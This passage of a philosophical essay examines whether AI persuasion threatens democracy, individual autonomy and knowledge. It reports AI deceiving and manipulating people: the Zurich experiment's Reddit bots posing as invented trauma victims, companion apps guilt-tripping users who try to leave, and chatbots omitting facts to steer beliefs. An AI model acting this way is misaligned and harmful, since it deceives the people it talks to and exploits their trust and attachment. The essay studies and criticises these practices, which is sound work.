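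A sceptic who relies on this record also has to assume that results about old media apply to long conversations. The record does include some in-person conversations, held by Working America's canvassers, but a canvasser who calls once with a script is a poor model for an assistant that can answer any objection and is there again the next day. Simon describes a study during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland in which talking to an AI changed people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements typically do. If such shifts fade before election day, as they did in Ohio, the old pattern will have held. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment with stealth persuasion had little effect, which is some evidence that longer exposure does not necessarily mean more influence.

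The campaign record is also weak evidence about other kinds of belief. Party preference is among the hardest attitudes to change, whereas ballot measures resemble most of the policy questions that researchers have given to chatbots. AI could have almost no effect on which party people vote for and still have a considerable effect on what they think about pension reform, a new vaccine or AI itself.

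### Disinformation, attention and loyalty

Williams thinks that much of the alarm comes from wrongly blaming online disinformation for populism, falling trust in institutions and resistance to public-health advice, as many commentators have done since 2016. If they were right, a technology that made disinformation cheaper and better would be very dangerous. But most people in Western democracies see little disinformation, and those who follow the news mostly rely on established outlets. The minority who consume a lot of disinformation tend to have had extreme or conspiratorial views already. They seek it out because they distrust institutions, so giving them more changes little.

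Simon and Altay make the same point in terms of supply and demand. People who dislike vaccines are far more likely than others to visit websites that attack them, and the internet already offers more of this material than its audience can read. Extra supply has an effect only where demand is unmet. Propagandists can also mislead people without AI, for example by putting a false caption on an old photograph.

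This argument works well against the idea that AI will turn large numbers of moderate people into extremists by flooding the internet. It is weaker on how disinformation affects people who already lean toward extremism. A Republican who comes to believe that Democrats stole an election may vote as before, but may also refuse to accept the result or threaten the officials who counted the votes. Williams replies that people who worry about this still overestimate how easy it is to persuade, but persuasion is easiest when the audience wants to believe the message.

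Attention is another limit, and Simon and Altay call it the "main bottleneck". Someone who produces a million false articles still has to find readers for them, and political messages compete with entertainment as well as with each other. Williams gives the example of YouTube, where the median video has forty views. Most people rely on a few sources they trust, and those sources would risk their reputations by using AI to deceive. People also judge the messages that reach them according to loyalties often formed early in life.

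This obstacle is real for a foreign government or a small campaign, but it is much smaller for the companies that run popular chatbots, because their users start the conversation themselves. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 survey in which only 7% of people got news from generative AI, but use has been growing since. They also expect people to trust chatbots more as chatbots become more accurate, and they see advantages in that, since an accurate chatbot may mislead people less than their friends do. They point out that friends are often wrong and people cope. But different friends make different mistakes, while a popular chatbot may make the same mistake in millions of conversations, which is the same problem the councillors with a single adviser had.

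In response to the fear of AI companions, Simon and Altay point to limited evidence that even long-term partners change each other's politics significantly. This is a fair reply to the prediction in *Risks from AI persuasion* of companions with a partner's influence. It isn't decisive, because couples often agree about politics when they meet, which leaves less to change. A company could also design a companion to change its user's politics, an aim few people have when they marry.

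Williams adds that governments, large companies and mainstream media will have better AI than their challengers, and so can beat them at persuasion. This would reassure only people who trust those institutions. Williams recognizes that it points to the opposite danger, that AI could entrench official opinion and drown out dissent. The concern is then about who controls AI, and the difficulty outsiders have in winning an audience does not address it, because these institutions already have one.

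### The harm that alarm can do

Some sceptics think that warnings about AI persuasion are themselves harmful. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people who believe politicians are using AI to rig elections may lose trust in elections even if this rarely happens. Politicians can exploit the same suspicion by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. Alarm may also distract from older threats, which Simon and Altay say include obstacles to voting and the intimidation of election officials.

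Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* warns that policies driven by fear could also limit free expression. It cites Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, who compared faked recordings of politicians to "an atomic bomb". There were real incidents in 2024, such as automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire not to vote. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results.

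The claim that alarm spreads distrust is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment in which people who saw a faked video found all kinds of media less credible, even though the researchers had told them the video was fake. Participants saw only one short video, and the researchers didn't check whether the distrust lasted. The claim is also about warnings, but the experiment tested the effect of seeing a fake.

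This claim is in some tension with the rest of the sceptical case. If mass persuasion usually fails, it is not obvious why mass warnings should succeed. One answer is that warnings about AI have advantages that propaganda lacks. They come from scientists, officials and newspapers that many people trust, and they encourage people to disbelieve what they read, which people already do too readily. If so, the kind of warning matters. People can check a warning that a particular chatbot favours one side on a particular issue, but a warning that anything they see may be fake gives them a reason to reject true reports along with false ones.

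## The view that persuasion can wrong a person even when it gives reasons

Even if the sceptics are right that AI changes few minds, it could still wrong the people it talks to. A salesman who lies to a hundred customers and fools three has wronged the other 97 too. Few people would dispute that about lies, but philosophers disagree about where legitimate argument ends and manipulation begins, and some think that even a persuader who offers only good reasons can wrong the listener.

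### What makes influence manipulative

Everyday manipulation includes guilt trips, nagging, flattery, exaggeration and making people doubt their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several attempts to define what these have in common, nearly all of which have difficulty accounting for some ordinary case.

One account is that manipulation changes what people do by bypassing their ability to reason about the options. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine. But the account misses cases like a teenager nagging for a new phone, where the parent weighs another week of nagging against the price and gives in. Philosophers can broaden the account to include every non-rational influence, but then it covers far too much, including wearing a suit to a job interview.

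Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Peer pressure is a counterexample because it can be manipulative without being hidden, as when teenagers press a friend to smoke and don't conceal their method or their aim.

According to Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers unjustified, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous. Emotional blackmail doesn't fit this account. If a man sincerely threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way, his friend may give in without believing anything false.

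Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation covers both cases, because it includes anyone who deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness of theirs. It does not explain what deception and pressure have in common. It may also be too broad. A host who notices that a guest is insecure and praises her coat to help her relax is playing on a weakness, but few people would call this manipulation. Shlomo Cohen does count such kindnesses as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad.

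Klenk's own account is about the manipulator's attitude. Manipulators want a certain result and don't care whether their method shows the other person any reason for it. This covers both liars and naggers. But the job applicant in a new suit is a problem for this account too, since few applicants consider whether the suit gives the employer a reason to hire them.

Some philosophers have given up looking for a definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often enough to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it really is a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice.

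### One appeal in four versions

The choice of account matters a good deal in particular cases. Imagine a charity whose chatbot invites questions about organ donation. The charity hopes that people will register as donors. Ruth, who is undecided, might meet any of four versions:

- **Balanced:** the chatbot tells Ruth who pays for it and that the charity wants her to register. It gives reasons on both sides, including a fact that puts some people off, which is that most donors die on a ventilator in intensive care.
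- **One-sided:** everything the chatbot tells her is true, but it leaves out the ventilator because its designers expect that to put her off.
- **Hidden funder:** the chatbot gives both sides but doesn't mention that a maker of transplant drugs pays for it.
- **Invented parent:** the chatbot gives accurate facts about donation while posing as a mother whose son died waiting for a heart.

Whether the chatbot manipulates Ruth depends on the account:

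| Account | Balanced | One-sided | Hidden funder | Invented parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict) | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes, if hidden motives count | Yes |
| Trickery | No | If the designers think the omitted fact should matter to her | If they want her to think it independent | Yes |
| Deception or weakness | No | If silence counts as deception | If silence counts as deception | Yes |
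| Indifference to her reasons | If they chose it only because it works | If they chose it only because it works | If they chose it only because it works | Almost certainly |

On the strict bypassing account, persuasion is wrong only if it bypasses reason. A rule based on this account would allow a chatbot to invent a parent whose child had died, because Ruth still thinks about what she reads.

The indifference account has a stranger result if the charity tries ten scripts and keeps the balanced one because it produces the most registrations. That may be manipulation on Klenk's account, although Ruth reads exactly what a charity that wanted her to be well informed would have sent. It seems odd to say that the charity has wronged her. But it would have sent her the script with the invented parent if that one had tested better, so she got the balanced script by luck and not because the charity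 respected her. Someone who checks only the transcript can't tell which motive the charity had.

### The case for rational persuasion

Most philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong but sometimes justified, for instance when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Harm can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong, since people also object to manipulation that benefits them. The usual explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, the ability to make one's own decisions. Sarah Buss doubts this, because manipulators normally rely on their victims to make their own choices. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people with false beliefs are less able to achieve what they have chosen, which is also a loss of autonomy.

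Claudia Mills gives a different explanation, which is that manipulators use reasons as "causal levers". A bad reason suits them as well as a good one if it moves the person. This is a fairly good description of a chatbot trained only to raise registrations, because its training would reward any argument that worked.

If these features make manipulation wrong, rational persuasion does not seem wrong, because the listener can inspect the reasons, reject them and decide. John Stuart Mill held a similar view, ruling out compulsion and control but allowing people to reason with others and persuade them (Cholbi 2016). The same view now guides tests of AI systems. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion respects autonomy because it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. The paper leaves open when rational persuasion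 might still cause harm.

Critics reject the two assumptions behind this standard view. The first is that offering someone a reason affects them only through the force of that reason. The second is that people can scrutinise a case properly even when the persuader has chosen what goes into it.

### Good reasons at the wrong time

In 2014 George Tsai argued that rational persuasion can be paternalistic. McKenna (2025) discusses Tsai's main example in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*. Several law schools and doctoral programmes in philosophy have just accepted Claire, who has a month to decide. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and doubts that she will think it through properly. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and other evidence in favour of law school. He makes his aim plain and isn't open to changing his mind.

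Peter does not lie, and his evidence may be excellent. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out the three conditions that Tsai thinks jointly make such persuasion paternalistic:

1. The persuader acts out of distrust in the other person's ability to gather and weigh the evidence for their own good.
2. The persuader conveys this distrust, directly or indirectly.
3. The persuader intrudes on the other person's thinking, so that they can't engage with the reasons independently.

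Tsai distinguishes the pressure of the reasons from the pressure Peter adds by giving them. Claire can't consider the income statistics without also considering that her father brought them to her that evening, hoping for a particular answer. Even if she chooses law for good reasons, the decision is less her own than it would have been. McKenna adds the case of a doctor who presses a patient to use a particular device. The arguments are sound, but the doctor also controls which treatments the patient can get.

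A chatbot has no parental authority, and its users have usually asked for its opinion and can close the window. In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai, Davis agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but thinks it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. On that view, most answers to a direct request would be unobjectionable. Tsai's point about timing is harder to dismiss, because chatbots answer so quickly. Someone who asks an assistant what her options are may get a recommendation within seconds, before she has formed any view of her own.

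Tsai's argument can count against even the balanced appeal for organ donation. Suppose the chatbot raises the subject the night before Ruth's operation because the charity doubts that she would ever consider it properly on her own. Even if every sentence is fair, she may reasonably feel that the charity should have left her alone.

### What rational persuasion can share with manipulation

Mitchell and Douglas make a broader case in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*. They list five features that plausibly make coercion, manipulation and similar influences wrong, and look for the same features in rational persuasion. The influence may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead them into a mistake, treat them as less than an equal, or harm them, or the persuader may lack the standing to influence them in that way. They assume rather than argue that each feature makes an influence pro tanto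 wrong.

In one of their examples, Daphne wants Charles to believe that the corner shop is open, though she has just seen that it is closed. She tells him only true things: the shop normally opens at this hour, the opening hours on its window sign include the present time, and none of the customers she met today mentioned a closure. All of this is real evidence, and it leads Charles to believe the shop is open, so Daphne has rationally persuaded him. But she has also led him to a false belief. If he walks to the shop, she has wasted his time and prevented him from acting on an accurate picture of his situation.

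Mitchell and Douglas take another example from Mills, in which a politician talks about jobs to conservative voters and leaves out his support for gay rights. At a rally of gay and lesbian campaigners, he talks about gay rights and leaves out his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills thought this acceptable, since nobody can cover every policy in one speech. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician chooses his topics by what wins votes, not by what matters most to the audience. They argue that he gives each group a false impression of what he has to say on subjects it cares about, and uses its members as tools for getting elected.

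Standing is the least familiar of the five features, though people appeal to it whenever they say that something is not their place. Suppose Bertha has just learned she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, gives her good but unrequested arguments for one option. It might have been appropriate for a close friend to do this, or for Alice to do it if Bertha had asked. Instead, Alice makes it harder for Bertha to think for herself and implies that she can't. If Bertha later realises that she would have chosen differently after proper reflection, Alice has also harmed her.

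The internet makes each of these cases easier to produce. Mitchell and Douglas identify five features of online settings that contribute:

- **Size:** there is so much material that someone can find true but unrepresentative evidence for almost anything, as Daphne did for the shop.
- **Connectivity:** a persuader can reach enormous numbers of people, so a weak case that convinces few of them still convinces many in total.
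- **Speed:** Bertha's browsing may bring her arguments about abortion before she has had time to think.
- **Precision:** the politician no longer needs separate rallies, because software can match each message to the people most likely to respond.
- **Disinhibition:** strangers offer advice online that they would keep to themselves in person.

Mitchell and Douglas wrote about people who post material online, and took no position on whether software can itself wrong anyone. Their argument also applies to companies that deploy chatbots, and it is stronger when a chatbot leaves out different facts for different people. A reporter can attend two of a politician's rallies and print what each audience did not hear, but comparing millions of private conversations is much harder. Whether tailoring also makes a message more effective is a separate question, and Mitchell and Douglas concede that the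 evidence that targeted political advertising works is limited.

Companion chatbots raise the problem of standing in an unusual form. Mitchell and Douglas imagine an internet celebrity, Alice, whom Bertha regards as a friend although Alice has never heard of her. Bertha's attachment gives Alice's arguments more influence, but Alice has none of the knowledge or concern that would entitle a friend to speak. A chatbot that stored its conversations with Bertha would at least have more information about her than Alice does. But it is doubtful that a company gains a friend's standing because its product behaves like a friend.

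In the organ donation cases, this approach counts against the one-sided chatbot for the same reason it counts against the politician. It also counts against hiding the funder, because Ruth gets a false impression of the speaker's motives. The invented parent is not a case of rational persuasion, since the son never existed, but the deception shares several of the features that can make rational persuasion wrong.

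The drawback of the approach is its breadth. Nearly every advertisement, campaign speech and piece of family advice has at least one of the five features to some degree. Mitchell and Douglas leave open how serious these wrongs are and when other considerations outweigh them, so they have given a reason to object to some persuasive chatbots but not yet a reason to ban them.

### Leaving out what might mislead

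Daphne wants Charles to believe something false. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a more sympathetic persuader. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some true facts about the development of the fetus that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

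1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that Bob might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out because she fears that it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob in three ways. He agreed to a discussion, but not to one conducted this way, and her method would stop working if he knew about it. She also substitutes her reasoning for his, when she could have given him the facts and explained why they don't matter. And any decisions he bases on the belief are less fully his own. Bob may end up with a true belief, but he won't know how to defend it when someone mentions the facts. And if Anna is mistaken, she has prevented Bob from correcting her.

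Anna could answer that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and can read more elsewhere. Breakey replies that Bob doesn't know there is anything to look for. She could also argue that steering Bob a little is justified if it gives him true beliefs about important matters. Breakey accepts this in rare emergencies, but points out that people don't normally think good consequences justify overriding someone's consent.

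Anna's case also fits poorly with Klenk's account of manipulation, because she is not indifferent to whether Bob has good reasons for his belief. She steers him because she wants him to reach a justified conclusion.

The fifth condition excuses much ordinary advocacy. Everyone expects barristers, salespeople and politicians to present one side, and can allow for it. A speaker with little time also doesn't have to mention every objection. Other cases are ambiguous, such as a close friend who sells cars. Ruth's case depends on what she is led to expect. If the charity's chatbot introduces itself as a campaigner for donation, she has fair warning that it may leave things out, but the same words could be rational manipulation if it presents itself as a place to get her questions answered.

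General-purpose assistants do poorly by this standard. People consult them as neutral sources, and lack of time hardly excuses an omission when the conversation can go on as long as the user likes. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, most replies that argued against the user did not mention that the model had a side. Breakey's fourth condition may not hold in those cases, since perhaps nobody decided to leave anything out.

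The objection would apply if a company told its assistant not to mention a vaccine's rare side effects because users tend to exaggerate them. The company might well be right about the users, but Breakey warns that systems for suppressing false claims can end up suppressing true ones, and that people who discover this may stop trusting a source that is otherwise good for them. The company could avoid most of the objection by having the assistant mention the side effects and explain how rare they are.

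### Arguing as a form of respect

Galley argues that holding back from persuading someone can be disrespectful too, although these criticisms might suggest that a considerate person or company would try to persuade people less. In one example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, talks to a waitress called Rebecca, who is five months pregnant. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has good evidence that it hasn't and will present it in his lecture, but he doesn't offer it to Rebecca because he considers her incapable of responding to it.

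David has left Rebecca alone, but Galley thinks he has treated her paternalistically, because he has decided for her that giving her reasons would be useless and sees her as something to manage rather than someone to talk to. Galley thinks David should instead assume that she has made a mistake that anyone might correct when given better evidence, perhaps by relying on poor sources. This creates a presumption against giving up on persuading someone because you distrust their ability to reason. It doesn't apply to people who stay silent for other reasons, such as being tired or in a hurry.

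This seems to conflict with Tsai, since anyone who tries to persuade must think the other person has missed something. Galley replies that Tsai's conditions are matters of degree. Peter went wrong by bringing so much evidence so soon, with such certainty, and by refusing to listen to Claire's side. If he had mentioned one article she might have missed, made clear that the decision was hers, and been willing to change his mind, he would have been helping her to think.

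The reply is convincing, but it concedes much of what Tsai wanted to show, including that good reasons can be given at the wrong time or in the wrong way. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether that is a fault in rational persuasion or only in how Peter went about it.

Galley's test is also hard for a persuasive chatbot to pass. The charity's chatbot may concede a point to Ruth, but the charity has already decided what it wants her to do. Unless someone there reads her objections and is prepared to act on them, the charity can change her mind without being open to changing its own. Galley is also suspicious of strategic friendliness when people adopt it because they doubt that argument alone would work, and many chatbots are friendly to everyone by default.

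The argument also counts against companies that avoid the problem by having their chatbots decline to discuss vaccines or conspiracy theories with people who hold strange views. If the companies assume such people are beyond reason, they are in David's position. That assumption is probably also false, given the experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

Galley takes the idea that persuaders should be open to learning from each other from Colin Marshall, but Marshall is less optimistic about politics. People have personal reasons for their political views. Marshall argues in *Political persuasion is prima facie disrespectful* (2024) that a persuader who ignores those reasons is insensitive, one who raises them openly is uncivil, and one who quietly appeals to them is manipulative. He still thinks political persuasion can be justified overall. The problem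 may be less severe for a chatbot in one respect, because people can choose to tell it their personal reasons and ask it to take them into account.

### The Reddit experiment

The secret Zurich experiment that Linch cites was a real counterpart to the invented parent. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling anyone, as Willison (2025) describes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The forum then had over 3.8 million members, and the bots made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the invented identities included a rape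 survivor and a Black person opposed to Black Lives Matter, besides the trauma counsellor.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in a post that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but maintained that "it was crucial to conduct a study of this kind" because of the topic's importance to society. The moderators, quoted by Willison, answered that "it is not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". The university at first stood by its approval of the study and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and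 highly unethical".

The members had asked strangers to challenge their opinions, so objections about standing and timing have little force here. But they had agreed to argue with people, under rules that excluded machines. The false identities were a further wrong. A survivor's account of an assault is evidence because the survivor lived through it, and readers who gave weight to these accounts were relying on experiences that nobody had had. They were misled in this way even if every general claim in the comments was true and their opinions became more accurate.

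The researchers' defence is a version of the argument that good consequences can justify manipulation. It has some force, since people may react differently if they know they are talking to a bot, and society needs to know what undisclosed bots can do. But it justifies at most the secrecy, because the researchers could have left out the invented trauma and still learned whether AI arguments change minds on a real forum.

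### Companions that make it hard to leave

The Zurich researchers reviewed comments before posting them, so the decision to use false identities was clearly theirs. Responsibility is less clear with companion apps, whose chatbots act as a user's friend or partner.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A GPT model played the user, chatting for a while before saying goodbye. Two people independently sorted the replies and identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, or that the companion would suffer if abandoned. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the farewell. Because a machine played the user, this part of the research shows what the apps do but not how many people would have stayed.

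Users can see that the companion is begging, so the hidden-influence account doesn't cover most of this, unless the relevant hidden influence is the company's interest in keeping people on the app. Rudinow's account fits better, because the replies exploit users' attachment and their reluctance to hurt someone who seems upset. The trickery account also applies if the companion can't suffer, since the user's guilt is then misplaced. These tactics may take up only a few minutes of someone's evening, but a lonely person who says goodnight to the app every day would face them each time.

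Perhaps no one at these companies decided to make users feel guilty. A system that tries many replies and keeps those that prolong conversations could end up producing replies that cause guilt without anyone intending it. Chatbots' slanted summaries and advice present the same difficulty, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises it for generative AI in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one answer, which is to ask whether the designers took enough care to prevent such influence.

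That answer is useful because it means we can hold a company responsible without proof of a plan, but it needs some standard of sufficient care. A modest standard for companion apps would require the company to say goodbye to its chatbot a few hundred times before release and have people read the replies.

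## The view that persuasive AI damages what people know and understand

A company's chatbot could treat users fairly in every conversation, by naming its sponsor, giving only real reasons and letting them leave whenever they like, and they could still end up knowing less. If they can no longer tell good arguments from bad ones, or stop working through arguments themselves, their beliefs will have weaker support than before. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that AI threatens humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Philosophers disagree about how this damage would come about. The weakest explanation, though the most obvious, is that it is irrational to let a machine persuade you.

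### Whether it is irrational to be persuaded by a machine

McKenna calls this explanation the Rationality Argument and rejects three versions of it. All three concern a favourable case, in which the AI gives genuine reasons and nobody uses it to deceive.

The simplest version of this view holds that changing your mind because of an AI's arguments is irrational in itself. An example from McKenna counts against it. A chatbot gives someone many good arguments for lower taxes, especially on the very rich, and after thinking them over the person becomes much less confident that the rich should pay more. Even if the rich should pay more, the person has responded rationally to new evidence. Experiments give this reply some support. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations with AI weakened several kinds of unfounded belief. The researchers found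 no sign that the AI became less persuasive when they described it as an expert, implying a human one, or made it sound more human. They conclude that people were persuaded by the facts and evidence, not by their attitudes to AI.

The second version of the argument starts from the problem that people need some reason to believe the facts they are given, but often can't check them. A reader can test a purely logical argument by thinking it through. But if the case for lower taxes depends on growth figures that the reader can't evaluate, the reader has to decide whether to trust whoever supplied them. Some philosophers think this kind of trust depends on a relationship between people, which would make it hard to extend to software. McKenna replies that other accounts of trust cover AI, and that there is no good reason to think AI less trustworthy than people in general. AI systems invent facts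 and absorb errors and biases from their training, but people also lie, make mistakes and obscure things.

That is a fair reply to a general distrust of AI, but comparing averages doesn't help much in judging a particular figure. People know roughly which acquaintances to ask about tax and which to ignore. They may find it much harder to tell one chatbot's good answers from its bad ones if, as Maynard suggests, it is equally fluent in both.

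The third version concedes that AI can persuade people rationally, but holds that they would be more rational if they had formed their views in some other way. McKenna considers two alternatives, thinking alone and talking to other people. Hardly anyone can work out most issues alone, and rationality depends on how well people respond to evidence, not on where they found it. If thinking for yourself has a special value, "understanding" is probably a better word for it than "rationality". As for talking to other people, a friend who knows Libya well would be a better guide to the fall of the Gaddafi regime than a language model's summary, but an ill-informed friend would be a worse one, and few people have friends who are well informed about everything.

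These replies defend the listener's reasoning, but someone can reason well and still lack knowledge. In Breakey's example, Bob responded sensibly to everything Anna told him, but his conclusion was insecure because she had left things out. A stronger argument would have to be about which arguments reach people, not how people respond to them.

### When being convinced is no longer good evidence

Suppose a car's fuel gauge reads half full, and the driver then learns that the needle is stuck. The driver no longer has any reason to think the tank is half full, but has not learned that it is empty. Philosophers call this kind of information an undercutting defeater. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes an automated reasoning system, explains that such a defeater undermines the connection between a premise and a conclusion. Finding the tank dry would instead count directly against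 the conclusion that it is half full.

Ari Deller's *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) argues that persuasive AI could make our sense of being convinced as uninformative as the stuck needle. McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a commentary on the article, summarises its reasoning, which comes to this:

1. Developers can train AI to be persuasive, because people can tell when something has persuaded them.
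2. They can't train it to be truthful so easily, because on difficult questions people often can't tell whether its answers are true.
3. AI will therefore become very good at arguing for any conclusion, true or false.
4. As these arguments spread, a large share of the persuasive arguments that people use will be bad ones, meaning that their conclusions are false or their reasons don't support them.
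5. The fact that an argument is persuasive will then no longer be a good sign that it is a good argument.
6. People who believe something because an AI-generated argument persuaded them will have an undercutting defeater for it, so they won't know it even if it is true.

Deller predicts that bad arguments will be common among the convincing ones, a prediction that could turn out to be false. This goes further than the old sceptical argument that we might be wrong about anything, which applies even to a driver with a working gauge.

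There is a little evidence that AI can argue well without judging arguments well. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that language models were excellent debaters, but their verdicts on debates agreed with human verdicts only about as often as expected by chance. Newer models may judge better, and assessing a debate is not the same as knowing the truth about its subject.

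The effect on a reader can be put in numbers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

odds that an argument is good, given that it convinced you = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance that a good argument convinces you ÷ chance that a bad one does

Suppose Maya is reading about road tolls, and half of the arguments she comes across are good, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 1. Good arguments convince her 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, which makes the odds 4 to 1, so an argument that convinces her has an 80% chance of being good. If AI then makes the bad arguments more persuasive, her position gets worse:

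| Good arguments convince her | Bad arguments convince her | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a convincing argument is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 64% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, being convinced gives Maya no evidence about whether tolls work, so she is back at the 50% she started with. This gives her less reason to think that tolls work, without being evidence against them. The table also suggests that the loss is gradual, since being convinced becomes weaker evidence with each row and there is no obvious row at which Maya stops knowing things.

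McKenna accepts that AI-generated arguments may be subject to a defeater, but thinks one can arise without superhuman persuasion. Language models can already write arguments for every side of a question that are about as persuasive as good human ones, at almost no cost. People with opposing commitments will use them to produce a huge number of arguments for incompatible conclusions. Many of these must be bad, and nobody will have time to examine more than a few.

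McKenna supports this with an analogy from Deller. Jewellers could tell diamonds from fakes by testing how well a stone conducted heat, until manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite in the 1990s. Moissanite also passes the test, and it didn't have to pass better than a diamond would to make the test unreliable, as long as there was a lot of it.

Quantity alone is not quite enough, though. If AI multiplied good and bad arguments equally, half of what Maya reads would still be good, and her judgement would be as reliable as before. Quantity has to change either the mixture or the reader:

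- **The mixture:** if only 10% of the arguments she reads are now good, one that convinces her has just a 31% chance of being good, even though no single bad argument has become more persuasive.
- **The reader:** if she has to skim, so that bad arguments convince her 50% of the time instead of 20%, the chance falls from 80% to about 62%.

McKenna's point about limited time supports the second possibility. The first is plausible if AI makes far-fetched positions, which human writers mostly didn't bother to defend, as easy to argue for as sensible ones.

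The example of intellectuals is a problem for Deller's view. They also argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad, yet few people conclude that we can't learn anything from intellectuals. McKenna thinks Deller's best answer is that people produce such arguments slowly and with effort, so the important difference is again quantity.

Sceptics might reply that epistemic vigilance will protect people. According to McKenna, Deller answers with a dilemma: either vigilance fails to stop AI from persuading people, and the problem remains, or it becomes so extreme that people reject good arguments along with bad ones and so lose knowledge. Simon and Altay's evidence on news makes the second outcome plausible, but it also suggests that people can be suspicious selectively, a possibility the dilemma leaves out.

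### Arguments of known and unknown origin

Maya's calculation assumes that her only evidence is her own reaction, which is rarely true. For example, a person or a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof, however convincing it feels. AI's skill at persuasion gives nobody a reason to doubt a proof they can check in this way. In a July 2026 comment on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not be worth reading.

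People who can't check an argument can often consider who made it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose post Daily Nous was discussing, calls this "evidence about evidence". People have some reason to take a text seriously if an expert wrote it, and more reason than if a language model had produced the same words. In Maya's calculation, the author's identity changes the odds she starts from. If nine in ten arguments by a particular economist are good, she can be 90% confident in the next one on that record alone, even when how persuasive she finds it is no guide to whether it is good.

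Other institutions can also vouch for an argument. Dale Miller replied to Schwitzgebel that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper. Another commenter objected that published papers vary greatly and that the author has usually thought hardest about the subject. On either view, the undercutting argument mainly threatens beliefs based on arguments that people can't check and whose source they don't know or have no reason to trust.

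More arguments may come to fit that description. In the same discussion, Eli Alshanetsky pointed out that no public method exists for verifying human authorship, so a journal that required it would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches. Braham shared an informal test that asked people to spot AI-written hotel reviews. Colleagues scored between 53% and 66%, where guessing would give about 50%, and another commenter scored 75%. Short, formulaic reviews are easy to fake, so this proves little about longer texts. But a trusted friend may also pass on a chatbot's argument, and the friend's reputation then supports something the friend never thought through. Schwitzgebel warns that experts who check a machine's draft are also at risk, because it is easier to agree with a text than to choose the words yourself.

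Chen and colleagues' experiment suggested that people may not become more cautious even when they know that an argument comes from AI. A defeater gives people a reason to be less confident without making them feel less confident. If Deller is right, people could lose much of their knowledge and be just as confident as before.

The argument depends on AI being unreliable about the truth. Deller writes about AI that is "super-persuasive but not super-truthful", and an AI that argued almost exclusively for true conclusions would have the opposite effect. If its good arguments convinced Maya 80% of the time and its bad ones only 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 40. She could then be about 98% sure of an argument that convinced her, and would be better off than she was with human arguments.

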